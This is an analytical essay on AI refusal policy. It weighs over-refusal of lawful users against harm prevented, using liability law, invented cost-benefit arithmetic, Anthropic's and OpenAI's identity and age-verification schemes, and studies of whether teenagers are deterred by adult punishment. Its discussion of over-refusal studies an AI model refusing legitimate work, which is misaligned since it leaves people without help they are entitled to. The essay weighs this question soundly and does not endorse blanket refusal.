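The closest precedent for anonymous users is defamation. *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?* (Perry and Zarsky, 2015) compares how several legal systems handle cases where the writer of a post is unknown. In the United States, the victim can generally sue only the writer. To identify the writer, the victim must get an internet address from the website and then a name from the internet provider. This legal process is slow and costly, and it may not identify the writer if the address belongs to a shared connection, such as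 a coffee shop's.

Israel does roughly the reverse. Its courts can sometimes hold the website liable but have no procedure for unmasking the writer. A website in that position has to check everything its users post, whereas the cost of unmasking a writer arises only when somebody complains. The website will also remove too much, because it may be sued for leaving up a defamatory post but loses almost nothing by taking down a lawful one. European law allows claims against both the writer and the website, which Perry and Zarsky think incurs both sets of costs.

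Their own proposal is "residual indirect liability". The writer alone is liable unless nobody can reasonably reach them, in which case the website is liable. England's Defamation Act 2013 comes close to this. When a victim complains about a post and cannot identify its author, the website can keep its defence by supplying the author's contact details or removing the post.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to refuse more only when authorities could not find the user. That would spare most lawful users the extra refusals, but it has two problems. First, some users can be found but not deterred, such as a 15-year-old who uses his real name and has no savings. Perry and Zarsky admit that a website could escape liability by naming a writer who cannot pay, but they consider this minor because the harm in a typical case is small. Second, removing a post after a complaint limits the damage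 to someone's reputation, but a developer cannot take back instructions that a user has already followed.

### From a legal duty to a company's choice

This work is about when the law should make an intermediary responsible for what other people do, but a developer can refuse a request without any law requiring it. The useful part for that decision is the comparison of who could stop the act, how much money and effort that would take, and what will happen if they don't. A developer can make that comparison whether or not a court would hold it liable.

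An AI developer has more control over harmful material than an ISP does, because its model writes the text or draws the picture, while an ISP passes on what other people have written. That was the Amsterdam court's reason for holding xAI responsible for preventing Grok's images. But an ISP may see an attack as it happens, while a developer may see only a request for a polite email.

In much of this literature, people "beyond the reach of law" are those who cannot pay damages. A student with no money is judgment-proof but may still be afraid of the police. Hamdani's example of music copiers with no money shows that lawsuits were a poor remedy, but it is weak evidence that nothing the law could do would have stopped them.

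### Whether gatekeepers turn away too many people

The standard objection is that gatekeepers are too cautious. The legal scholar Neal Katyal warned in 2001 that ISPs gain so little from a risky subscriber that liability would lead them to drop such subscribers. Lichtman and Posner quote the warning and note that Katyal did not oppose liability in every case.

Hamdani illustrates the problem with Yale University. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale, whose students were using its network to swap songs on Napster, and Yale promptly blocked the service. The students lost the benefits of Napster, including any lawful use, while Yale gave up very little. The problem varies by business. An auction site that takes a share of each sale has more reason to be careful, because it loses money whenever it removes a lawful listing. Hamdani would therefore keep some liability but adjust it, for instance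 by lowering penalties or having a court or regulator decide how much monitoring is enough.

Lichtman and Posner reply that sellers in any competitive market earn little from the last customer. The real problem, in their view, is that friends, shops and others benefit when someone is online, and the subscriber doesn't fully consider this when deciding whether to pay. But they point out that many markets have this problem. Restaurants bring business to their neighbours, yet nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code. If liability raises the price of access and drives away subscribers who benefit others, they would have the government subsidise access and keep the liability. They add that viruses drive people off the internet too, and do so less selectively than an ISP that charges risky customers more.

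This reply works well for prices but less well for refusals. A subsidy can keep a customer who would otherwise leave over the cost, but it doesn't help a security researcher get an answer the model has declined to give. The point about selectivity is also weaker for refusals. An ISP can single out a risky subscriber, whereas a model with no information about its users has to refuse everyone who asks the same thing.

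A developer without legal liability could refuse too much or too little, because it captures only part of a good answer's value to the user and bears only part of the harm a bad answer does to the victim. It will refuse too much if it fears a scandal more than losing a few annoyed customers, and it will probably refuse too little if customers readily move to a more permissive rival and victims cannot sue. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article about businesses that regulators enlist to police other firms, warns that a poorly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The warning also applies to AI refusals, since users can rarely appeal them.

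### Order without liability

In *Internet Security without Law*, Dourado (2012) objects that Lichtman and Posner overlooked how much ISPs were already doing. Networks exchange traffic mostly under informal agreements, and either side can end one if the other shelters criminals. Of the 142,210 traffic-exchange agreements in a survey he cites, more than 99.5 per cent were handshake deals.

Dourado's main example is McColo, a Californian company that hosted websites and servers for criminal gangs. In November 2008 the reporter Brian Krebs showed his evidence to the two large networks that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off, one of them within the hour. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once, and online retail fraud dropped from nearly $250,000 a day to almost nothing. He fears that formal liability would undermine this kind of cooperation. ISPs would share less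 information if someone could use it against them in court, and legal standards would lag behind the attackers.

That objection concerns a legal duty and does not weaken the case for voluntary refusals. If anything it helps that case, since McColo's customers lost their service because private companies stopped dealing with their host, whether or not the gangs feared prison. But Dourado's figures show only the immediate effect, not how long it lasted. He also reports that hosts willing to tolerate criminals can charge up to ten times the normal price, which gave other hosts a strong financial incentive to replace McColo. Criminals also organise, and Lusthaus (2025) studied how they govern their own industry, drawing on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals.

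AI developers also have less power over one another than ISPs do. An ISP's network is of little use once other networks disconnect it. But an AI company can sell a permissive model without its rivals' cooperation, and nobody can disconnect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Informal norms among developers may still do some good, but probably less than similar norms among ISPs did in the McColo case.

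### When undeterrable users make refusals more valuable

The legal argument that prevention becomes more attractive as punishment gets weaker holds only if prevention works on the people whom punishment does not deter. Simple algebra shows how well it has to work.

Suppose N people would misuse a model if nothing stood in their way. A share u of them cannot be deterred. Enforcement deters a fraction d of the others. Without refusals, the people who go ahead are all N × u of the undeterrable and N × (1 − u)(1 − d) of the rest. Now let the model refuse. Refusals stop a fraction R of the undeterrable people, and a fraction r of the deterrable people whom enforcement failed to put off. If each person commits one act, refusals prevent

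N[uR + (1 − u)(1 − d)r]

acts. Keep N fixed and turn one deterrable person into an undeterrable one. Refusals gain R of an act from the change and lose (1 − d)r. A larger share of undeterrable people therefore makes refusals more valuable only if

R > (1 − d)r

The right-hand side is smaller than r because enforcement has already deterred some of the deterrable people, and refusals add nothing for them. So refusals can be somewhat less effective against undeterrable people than against deterrable ones and still become more valuable as the undeterrable share grows.

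Take 1,000 would-be misusers, with d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, so that (1 − d)r is 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

| Fraction of undeterrable people whom refusals stop (R) | Acts prevented if 10% are undeterrable | Acts prevented if 50% are undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 150 |

Without refusals, there would be 460 acts if a tenth of the people were undeterrable and 700 if half were. In the middle row, refusals prevent the same number of acts in both cases, despite this increase. In the bottom row, they prevent fewer when half are undeterrable, because some people whom refusals would stop are replaced by people who get around them.

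R has to be measured by how many people give up or fail, which is a stricter test than counting the requests that the model declines. R may well be low for professional fraudsters and high for impulsive teenagers. Later sections cover the evidence on R and d.

The condition compares two populations of the same size. If 100 undeterrable people joined the original 1,000 instead of replacing some of them, refusals would prevent 100 × R more acts, so the case for refusals would be stronger for any R above zero. If R is 0.1, refusals would prevent only ten more acts, and a developer would have to decide whether that justifies a stricter model.

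The formula also leaves out incapacitation. If bans already stop some undeterrable people before they do any harm, refusals have fewer acts left to prevent.

### The cost to lawful users

Suppose 100,000 lawful users send similar requests and the model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. If each of those 2,000 people loses 40 units of value, lawful users lose 80,000 units in total. If each prevented act would have done 500 units of harm, the policy has to prevent 160 acts to offset that loss.

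Every figure in the first two rows of the table passes that test. In the bottom row, refusals prevent 190 acts when a tenth of the misusers are undeterrable, which is enough to make refusals worthwhile, but only 150 when half are, which is not enough. So if R is low enough, a growing share of undeterrable misusers can turn a worthwhile refusal policy into a bad one. In that case, the developer would do better to spend its effort on something that does stop undeterrable misusers.

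The calculation changes if undeterrable people do more damage. Write H for the average harm of an act by an undeterrable person and h for the average harm of an act by anyone else. A larger share of undeterrable people then raises the value of refusals if

R × H > (1 − d) × r × h

If professionals' acts are ten times as harmful as everyone else's, R has to exceed only 0.02 in the example. Refusals that stop one professional in twenty would be enough.

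### Harm that nobody can undo

For the worst harms, the case for prevention is strong even if everybody fears prison. Suppose ten people are tempted to cause a disaster that would cost 100 million, all of them can be deterred, and the threat of punishment deters 95 per cent of such people. That still leaves an average of half a disaster. If refusals stop half of the remaining attempts, they prevent a quarter of a disaster, worth 25 million, and cost lawful users 80,000. The case would be stronger if some of the ten could not be deterred.

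Harm at this scale is also too large to compensate afterwards. Shavell suggests that governments regulate cinemas and nuclear plants in advance because a fire or a leak could do far more damage than the owner could pay for. When the harm is large enough, everybody is judgment-proof, and Lichtman and Posner concede that this can include the intermediary. An AI company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe that its model helped to cause, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it little reason to be careful.

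Enforcement is also less useful against irreversible harm, because it improves with repetition. Investigators learn from one fraud what to look for in the next, but that helps little if the first act does all the damage.

The stakes also change how suspicious a request has to be before a model should refuse it. Let p be the chance that the person asking will go on to do harm h if the model answers, s the chance that a refusal stops them, and c the cost of refusing an honest person. Refusing is worthwhile when

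p × s × h > (1 − p) × c

With s at 0.5, c at 40 and a harm of 500, the model should refuse only if p is above about 14 per cent. With a harm of 100 million, the threshold falls below one in a million. In the earlier example, the odds of fraud after a single suspicious request were about 1 to 500. That is far below the first threshold and far above the second, so the same level of suspicion would justify refusing a request that could help cause a disaster, but not a request for help with an email.

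Applied carelessly, this reasoning would let a developer refuse nearly all biology questions by imagining a bad enough outcome. But the value of a refusal also depends on s, the share of misusers it stops. That share is close to zero when the answer is in any textbook, and if it is zero, no amount of harm makes the refusal worthwhile. The argument is strongest for the parts of a catastrophic plan where the attacker would struggle to replace the model's help.

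## The case for identifying users and matching access to accountability

A developer that knows nothing about the person asking has to give everyone the same answer. Supporters of a third position want developers to identify their users, relax refusals for those who would be held accountable for any misuse, and keep refusals strict for everyone else.

Identifying users helps partly by deterring misuse, because a named user has more to fear than an anonymous one. But sorting users can help even if nobody fears punishment. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for working attack code and 100 of them mean harm. As in the earlier examples, each harmful act does 500 units of harm, refusing misusers stops half of them, and each honest user who is refused loses 40 units. Refusing everyone would prevent 25,000 units of harm, but honest users would lose 36,000, so a developer that can't tell the two groups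 apart should answer everyone.

Now suppose users can prove who they are, and 600 honest users and five misusers do so. The developer answers them and refuses the other 395. Those refusals prevent 23,750 units of harm, while the 300 honest users refused lose 12,000 units of benefit. Refusing is now worthwhile because misusers make up almost a quarter of the unverified group, compared with a tenth of the original thousand.

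The net gain of 11,750 leaves out the burden of the check. If each of the 600 verified honest users loses more than about 20 units in time and privacy, the gain disappears. It also disappears if too few honest users take part. If only 200 were verified, the other 700 would lose 28,000 units to refusals, which is more than the harm prevented.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

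Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the split exists because attackers can exploit flaws with the same skills that security teams use to find and fix them. The company's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, although they still review code and help fix known problems.

Strict defaults burden lawful users without some such exception, and Anthropic has already had to loosen one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. The cut suggests that a better filter can let many lawful users through without checking their identity, though the company may also have accepted a little more risk, so not all the blocks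 it removed were necessarily mistakes. Identity checks are most useful for the remaining requests, where an honest virologist and a dangerous one would ask the same question.

OpenAI has an identity-based scheme of its own for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026.

### How vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, sets out three levels of access. The two higher levels cover penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

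| Level | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

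Applicants first show who they are. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants next show why they need the access. For the Defense level, a description of their security work is enough. A testing firm applying for the Red Team level needs something like an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized level.

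After approving members, Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. Some requests stay off limits at every level, including help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which even five misusers among 605 verified people are too many when the possible harm is large enough.

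The scheme also fits the idea of matching access to accountability, because only organisations can reach the upper levels, and a registered company has a reputation, clients and assets to lose. But Anthropic does not explain its rules in terms of how easily a court could punish the applicant. Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, eligibility depends on the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is, and the risk that somebody diverts the capability to another use, so an applicant whom a court could punish could still fail on all three.

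### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users because few of them would upload a passport to get help with homework. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. The system keeps checking new signals and can move a user into a stricter teenage setting at any time. An adult wrongly placed in that setting can appeal by confirming their age with Persona, an outside verification company that Anthropic also uses.

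*OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*, an early account of the plan, says the system would default to the stricter setting in ambiguous cases. The effect on adults depends on error rates, which OpenAI's latest announcement does not give, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

Invented figures show why the rates matter. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and the system recognises 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. The teenage setting then holds 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, while 10,000 minors keep the adult version. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, so that it recognised 98 per cent of minors but misplaced 15 per cent of adults, the teenage setting would gain 8,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and adults would outnumber minors there.

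An appeal helps adults mistaken for minors, but only if they realise why ChatGPT has become stricter and are willing to prove their age. Minors mistaken for adults are harder to deal with, because they have no reason to complain. A teenager who wants help with an attack also has a reason to seem older, so the system may work worst on the few minors it is most important to catch.

### The limits of 30 October 2026

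OpenAI announced new restrictions on violent content on 30 October 2026, in a post that also mentioned its referrals to the police. Some of the restrictions depend on age. ChatGPT will limit the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even when nothing in the chat suggests they want to hurt anyone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) notes that earlier rules already barred help with planning violence and limited help that might lead a teenager to a weapon. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm a violent situation, look for support, or get help contacting an adult they trust.

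Other limits depend on what a user has been saying. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the post, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that people could misuse if recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same caution to everyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning signs. If a user of any age seems fixated on violence or seriously harming somebody, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several chats end this way. The post doesn't define a warning sign, and OpenAI says it is still working out how to recognise one reliably.

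ChatGPT's limits on discussing past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking," OpenAI wrote in a passage that Constantin quotes. ChatGPT will give less detail about the attacks and the people who carried them out, even if the same facts are elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including by describing the weapons and how the attacker got them, and it will limit detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask about the effects on victims and how to spot warning signs.

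OpenAI expected to start introducing these measures within weeks. It also promised to publish a Community Safety Report twice a year. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026.

The limits depend less on judging a user's intentions than OpenAI's earlier approach did. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described training ChatGPT to tell fictional, historical or political talk of violence from dangerous talk, and to draw a line when a conversation moved towards threats. Now a curious 16-year-old and a dangerous one will get the same reduced answer about weapons. A historian and a would-be imitator who ask about a past attack will also get the same reduced answer, because OpenAI doesn't sort users on that subject and offers no way to earn an exemption.

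### Why teenagers get stricter limits

Minors usually face lighter penalties, so a concern about deterrence would support OpenAI's rules for teenagers, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI adopted them for that reason. Bot Mutiny's point-by-point summary of the post does not mention how courts treat minors. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes the aim as preventing real-world violence, at a time of growing scrutiny of the risks chatbots pose to young users.

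OpenAI's other statements about teenagers are about their welfare. *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (June 2026) argues that AI for young people should suit their age and support healthy development, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* likewise argues that teenagers should have access to AI with protections designed for them.

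The October rules' limits on weapons and security systems seem to be aimed at least partly at preventing misuse by teenagers, not just at protecting them. A 15-year-old who learns how to defeat a burglar alarm is mainly a danger to the owner of the house. Either of two reasons would justify these limits even if courts punished teenagers exactly as they punish adults. Few 15-year-olds have a professional need to get past a security system, so refusing them does less harm than refusing a locksmith. A developer might also think that teenagers are more likely to act on impulse.

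Bot Mutiny and Constantin do not report OpenAI giving deterrence as a reason for the limits on past attacks either. Those limits might seem more closely linked to deterrence, since knowing a user's name does little to frighten somebody who plans to die.

### Whom identification makes easier to deter

The invented figures from the first section show how far identification could restore the threat of punishment. The gain from the offence is still 500, and the last column assumes that investigators always identify the offender.

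| Would-be offender | Expected cost before | Expected cost if identification were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | 60 | 6,000 |
| Minor | 120 | 1,200 |
| Person abroad | 20 | 200 |
| Indifferent attacker | 0 | 0 |

No identity check can raise the expected cost all the way to the figure in the last column, because someone still has to notice the misuse and connect it with an account. That is one reason for Anthropic to insist on keeping its members' data. Still, the anonymous adult's expected cost starts so low, and the figure in the last column is so high, that even an imperfect check could be enough to deter misuse. In this example, identifying one offender in ten would raise the expected cost to 600.

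The minor also crosses the line, at an identification rate of about 42 per cent. But age prediction estimates a user's age without establishing their name, so a teenager in the stricter setting is as anonymous as before. Any protection this gives other people comes from the extra refusals. To deter teenagers as well, OpenAI would have to ask them for identity documents, which many of them don't have, and then pass their names to somebody who would act on them.

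Developers could also alert a parent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for suspensions. A teenager who is not deterred by the juvenile courts may still care a good deal about what happens at home. Nagin thinks informal consequences like these can matter more than a court sentence. The alerts work only if the parent has linked the account and the message arrives.

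The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Published in October 2026 by the institute, which is part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, it tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teenage version in August, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, without triggering any alerts. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The alert tests also concerned self-harm, so they show little about alerts for violence. Because the accounts were registered to teenagers from the start, the tests did not measure how well OpenAI guesses a user's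 age.

Identifying a person abroad does little, even when the identification is certain, because the obstacle is bringing them to court. Vetting can still help by denying that person access. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that somebody could compel them to hand over their access. Refusing access based on where an applicant operates doesn't depend on the applicant fearing punishment.

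The same goes for an attacker who is indifferent to punishment. Somebody planning to die would not mind giving a real name, but probably doesn't have a testing firm with a year of history and two certified employees. The lowest level of access is a weaker obstacle, because an individual on a paid plan can apply with a passport and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. An attacker who already works at an approved company may not need to apply at all.

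### Borrowed and stolen access

An identity check is useful only if the person who passes it is the one who uses the account. The live selfie is meant to stop people from applying with borrowed documents. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* explains that the check compares the applicant's face with the document they present.

An identity check can't establish who is typing a month later. A thief may steal a password or an API key, the code that lets a program use a model without anyone logging in. Stolen access is worse than an ordinary anonymous account because it comes with weaker refusals and because any investigation starts with the wrong person.

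Anthropic therefore makes applicants confirm that they have security measures in place. At the Defense level they need a second login step besides a password, and keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 the second step must resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. The upper levels add background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Expiring keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, though seven days may be plenty for writing one piece of attack code. Anthropic also relies partly on each organisation to report its measures truthfully.

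Teenagers have easier ways around an age check, such as using a parent's account or asking an older brother to complete it. Combining identity checks with age prediction can help here. An identity check happens once, but age prediction continues to analyze how the account is used, so it might flag a 45-year-old's account when someone starts using it for algebra homework. It might also misclassify the 45-year-old as a child when she is helping one with homework.

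### Privacy and people without papers

TechRadar quotes Anthropic as saying that it checks identities because being responsible with powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". It also reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data. According to Anthropic, Persona holds the documents and selfies and must delete them within set limits. Anthropic can view the records, for instance when someone appeals, but does not copy the images to its own systems. This leaves fewer places to steal the images from, but they could still be stolen, and people can't change their faces as they would a password.

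Age prediction requires less from each person but involves many more people, because OpenAI has to study how adults behave to find the minors among them. OpenAI has said that safety and privacy are sometimes in tension. A commentary at Tech Policy Press accepts that the tension is real but questions whether one has to be traded for the other. For example, a system could tell the developer only that someone is over 18, which would answer much of the privacy objection to age checks. But a developer that never learns a user's name cannot give it to the police, so the most private checks add almost nothing to deterrence.

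Access checks do the most harm to lawful users who cannot pass them. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents as proof of identity. A refugee who is an excellent security researcher but has only temporary papers could therefore fail the identity check. The security programme also excludes people on the free plan. Independent researchers can get the lowest level of access, but a lone penetration tester cannot apply for the level designed for penetration testing.

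Other defenders are excluded because of where they are. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia, so a hospital's security team there cannot apply however good its documents are. Even in a country that Anthropic serves, an applicant may fail because of laws they had no part in making. These defenders face criminals who can attack across borders and may be using a stolen account or another company's model. Rejected applicants keep the ordinary version of Claude and can reapply after seven days, but reapplying only helps if the obstacle was something they can fix, such as incomplete paperwork, rather than their government.

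## Does the threat of punishment deter teenagers?

Courts' leniency toward minors weakens deterrence only if teenagers would respond to harsher treatment. In most US states, a teenager who commits a burglary the day before turning 18 goes to juvenile court, but the same crime a day later leads to adult court, which is more likely to lock people up and does so for longer. If teenagers fear adult sentences, fewer of them should offend as soon as they turn 18. An age-of-majority study tests for this sudden drop.

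### Comparing the weeks around a birthday

A simple comparison of 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds can't show whether the threat of adult court deters teenagers, because offending tends to fall in the late teens anyway. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 teenagers with an arrest record, police might arrest 50 in the week after their 17th birthday, 25 in the week after their 18th and 15 in the week after their 19th, with a steady decline in between. Average weekly arrests would fall by almost half, from 37.5 at age 17 to 20 at age 18, even if the threat of adult court deterred none of them.

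An age-of-majority study uses the trend in arrests before the 18th birthday to predict the number just after it, then compares that prediction with the actual number. If the trend predicts 25 arrests and police make only 20, the drop is 20 per cent. The method assumes that nothing relevant to crime except the punishment changes abruptly at 18. People also gain the right to vote at that age, but that is unlikely to affect whether they commit burglary.

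Looking at arrests week by week also helps to separate deterrence from incapacitation. Adult courts lock people up for longer, so a year after the birthday many of the most active offenders may be in jail, and arrests would fall even if the threat of punishment deterred nobody. In the first week, hardly any of them can be serving an adult sentence.

The main difficulty is that arrest counts vary by chance from week to week. When the trend predicts 25 arrests, the actual number will often be five higher or lower, so one week's count is weak evidence. Researchers therefore fit a curve to all the weeks between ages 17 and 19 and test whether it has a step at 18.

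### The Florida arrests

In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, a 2009 working paper published in final form in 2017, the economists Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 people whom Florida police had arrested for a felony before they turned 17. They used records with exact dates of birth and of each offence, and counted arrests for serious crimes such as robbery, assault, burglary and theft.

At 18, the chance that an arrest led to prison or jail jumped from about 3 per cent to 17 per cent, and the expected time in custody more than tripled. But the curve had almost no step. The log-odds of arrest (the logarithm of the chance of arrest divided by the chance of no arrest) fell by 0.018. For events this rare, that is a fall of just under 2 per cent in the weekly chance of arrest, so the 25 arrests in the example would become about 24.6. The estimate is compatible with no fall, but it rules out a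 fall of 11 per cent or more, which would have taken the 25 down to about 22.

Lee and McCrary tried other shapes of curve and got results ranging from a fall of 0.065 to a rise of 0.029, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The step was about the same for violent and property crime. They also made 20 estimates for subgroups, divided by race, county size and type of earlier offence, and found no clear drop in any of them.

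They then asked how large the drop should have been if these teenagers weighed costs and benefits as Becker described. They extended his model to a person who meets a criminal opportunity every day and knows that an arrest may mean many days in custody. The extended model predicts that someone who values next year at 95 per cent of this year would nearly give up crime at 18. The log-odds would fall by 2.76, leaving fewer than two of the 25 weekly arrests. Lee and McCrary concluded that young offenders have very short time horizons and see little difference between a long stretch in custody and a short one.

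However, the model assumes that people know the penalties, and someone who has never heard that they change at 18 would behave just like someone who doesn't care. Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Crime and Expected Punishment*, found that young people's perceived chance of jail rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, beyond the general effect of getting older. The actual chance appears to rise substantially more.

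Ignorance of the penalty is probably a weaker explanation in Florida than elsewhere, because everyone in the sample had been arrested. Lee and McCrary cite interviews from the 1980s in which a 12-year-old caught stealing from cars said that police had come to his school and told him about the adult courts. It still matters whether teenagers don't know the penalty or think only about the next few days, because a warning can fix only the lack of knowledge.

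### Studies that found larger drops

Other researchers have looked at the same birthday with different data. The best-known result comes from the economist Steven Levitt, who used figures for whole US states in *Juvenile Crime and Punishment* (1997, journal version 1998). Braakmann (2013), in *Deterrence and age thresholds in punishment in British criminal law*, used a survey that interviewed the same young people in England and Wales every year from 2003 to 2006 and let them type their answers about crime into a computer. Lovett (2018), in *Do Greater Sanctions Deter Youth Crime?*, used Californian records. These cover all adult and juvenile crime in the state, according to an earlier presentation of the work, *Sanction Intensity and Adolescent Rationality* (Lovett and Xue, 2018). Hjalmarsson also checked whether self-reported crime changed along with beliefs about jail.

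| Study | Data | Change on reaching the adult age |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt | US states, yearly | Violent crime fell almost 4% where juvenile courts were most lenient compared with adult courts, and rose 23% where they were relatively harsh |
| Lee and McCrary | 64,073 people with felony arrests in Florida, weekly | About 2% fewer arrests; a fall of 11% or more ruled out |
| Braakmann | 2,559 people in England and Wales, yearly | 8–10% less likely to report any offence |
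| Lovett | All recorded crime in California | 10–12% less violent crime |
| Hjalmarsson | US survey, self-reported crime | Little consistent evidence of a fall |

Levitt's percentages come from *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment* (1998), a summary by NBER, the US research bureau that issued his working paper. The result was striking because the two groups of states differed by about 27 percentage points; the fall of 4 per cent is not large in itself. Levitt also calculated that changes in relative punishment could explain 60 per cent of the difference in growth between juvenile and adult violent crime from 1978 to 1993.

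Economists compare such results by elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1 per cent increase in punishment. Using Levitt's figures, Lee and McCrary calculate an elasticity of about −0.40 for violent crime, which means that 10 per cent longer sentences would reduce violent crime by about 4 per cent. They consider −0.13 the strongest elasticity possible given their own data.

Much of that difference could come from incapacitation, which yearly data can't separate from deterrence. In Florida, about 20 per cent of people arrested just before their 18th birthday were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10 per cent of those arrested just after it, most likely because the adult system was still holding many of the older group. A researcher with only yearly figures would see less crime among 18-year-olds and might attribute it to deterrence. Levitt thought the change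 at adulthood was too sharp for incapacitation to explain all of it, but a few weeks of adult custody are enough to change yearly figures sharply.

The two studies also counted different people. Levitt's state totals include teenagers who had never been in trouble before, and a threat would plausibly work better on them than on teenagers with several arrests. *Estimating the Impact of the Age of Criminal Majority* (Mueller-Smith, Pyle and Walker, 2022) gives some reason to doubt this. It examined first-time felony defendants in Wayne County, Michigan, which contains Detroit, when 17-year-olds there were treated as adults. About as many cases arose just after the 17th birthday as just before it, so the threat of adult punishment did not seem to deter beginners either.

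Lovett's result is closer to the Florida one than it looks. A true fall of 10 per cent would fit both, and his elasticity estimates, from −0.145 to −0.174, are only slightly stronger than Lee and McCrary's limit. His conference abstract gives no margin of error, so it is hard to say whether the two results conflict.

Braakmann's survey picks up crimes that police never recorded, and only 5 per cent of the people in it had ever been arrested, so incapacitation can't explain the drop. But the size of the drop is puzzling, because he describes it as a percentage while the form of his model suggests percentage points. People admitted an offence in the past year in about 23 per cent of answers, so a fall of 8 to 10 points would mean that more than a third of young offenders stopped at 18. He knew ages only in whole years, and people often leave home or start work in the year they turn 18. He allowed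 for many such changes and got much the same answer. However, he found a further fall at 21, when the main legal change was a move from young offender institutions to ordinary prisons. That change seems unlikely to have deterred many people, so I suspect that both falls partly reflect people growing up.

### What arrest records can miss

Arora's *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, a 2018 working paper published in a journal in 2023, raised two objections to age-of-majority studies in general.

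The simpler explanation is that police record fewer of the offences minors commit. US officers can't drop a juvenile off at the county jail, and they have only 48 hours to file charges, so they have a reason to let some cases go. That reason disappears once the law treats the offender as an adult. Arora found that recorded crime jumps at the age when this happens, whether the state sets it at 17 or 18.

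Police records could hide deterrence if police record a larger share of offences after the birthday. Suppose offences fall from 100 a week to 90 at the birthday, while the share that police record rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The records would show 50 offences a week before the birthday and 49.5 after it.

Lee and McCrary had anticipated the problem, so they left out minor crimes, which an officer might overlook, and studied only teenagers who already had a record. They also started their data after a 1994 law required Florida's police to forward juvenile felony records to the state. Arora replies that the jump in recorded crime appears even for the most serious offences. The Florida figure may therefore understate deterrence, but probably not by much. For a true fall of 20 per cent to appear as one of 2 per cent, the share of serious felonies that police recorded would have had to rise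 by more than a fifth overnight.

Her other objection is that the studies treat crime as a series of isolated decisions. A boy who joins a gang at 14 gains contacts and experience that make later crimes pay better. If he knows that penalties will rise at 17, those contacts and experience are worth less to him, and he may leave the gang at 16 or never join. The threat would then have deterred him without causing the drop in crime at 17 that researchers look for.

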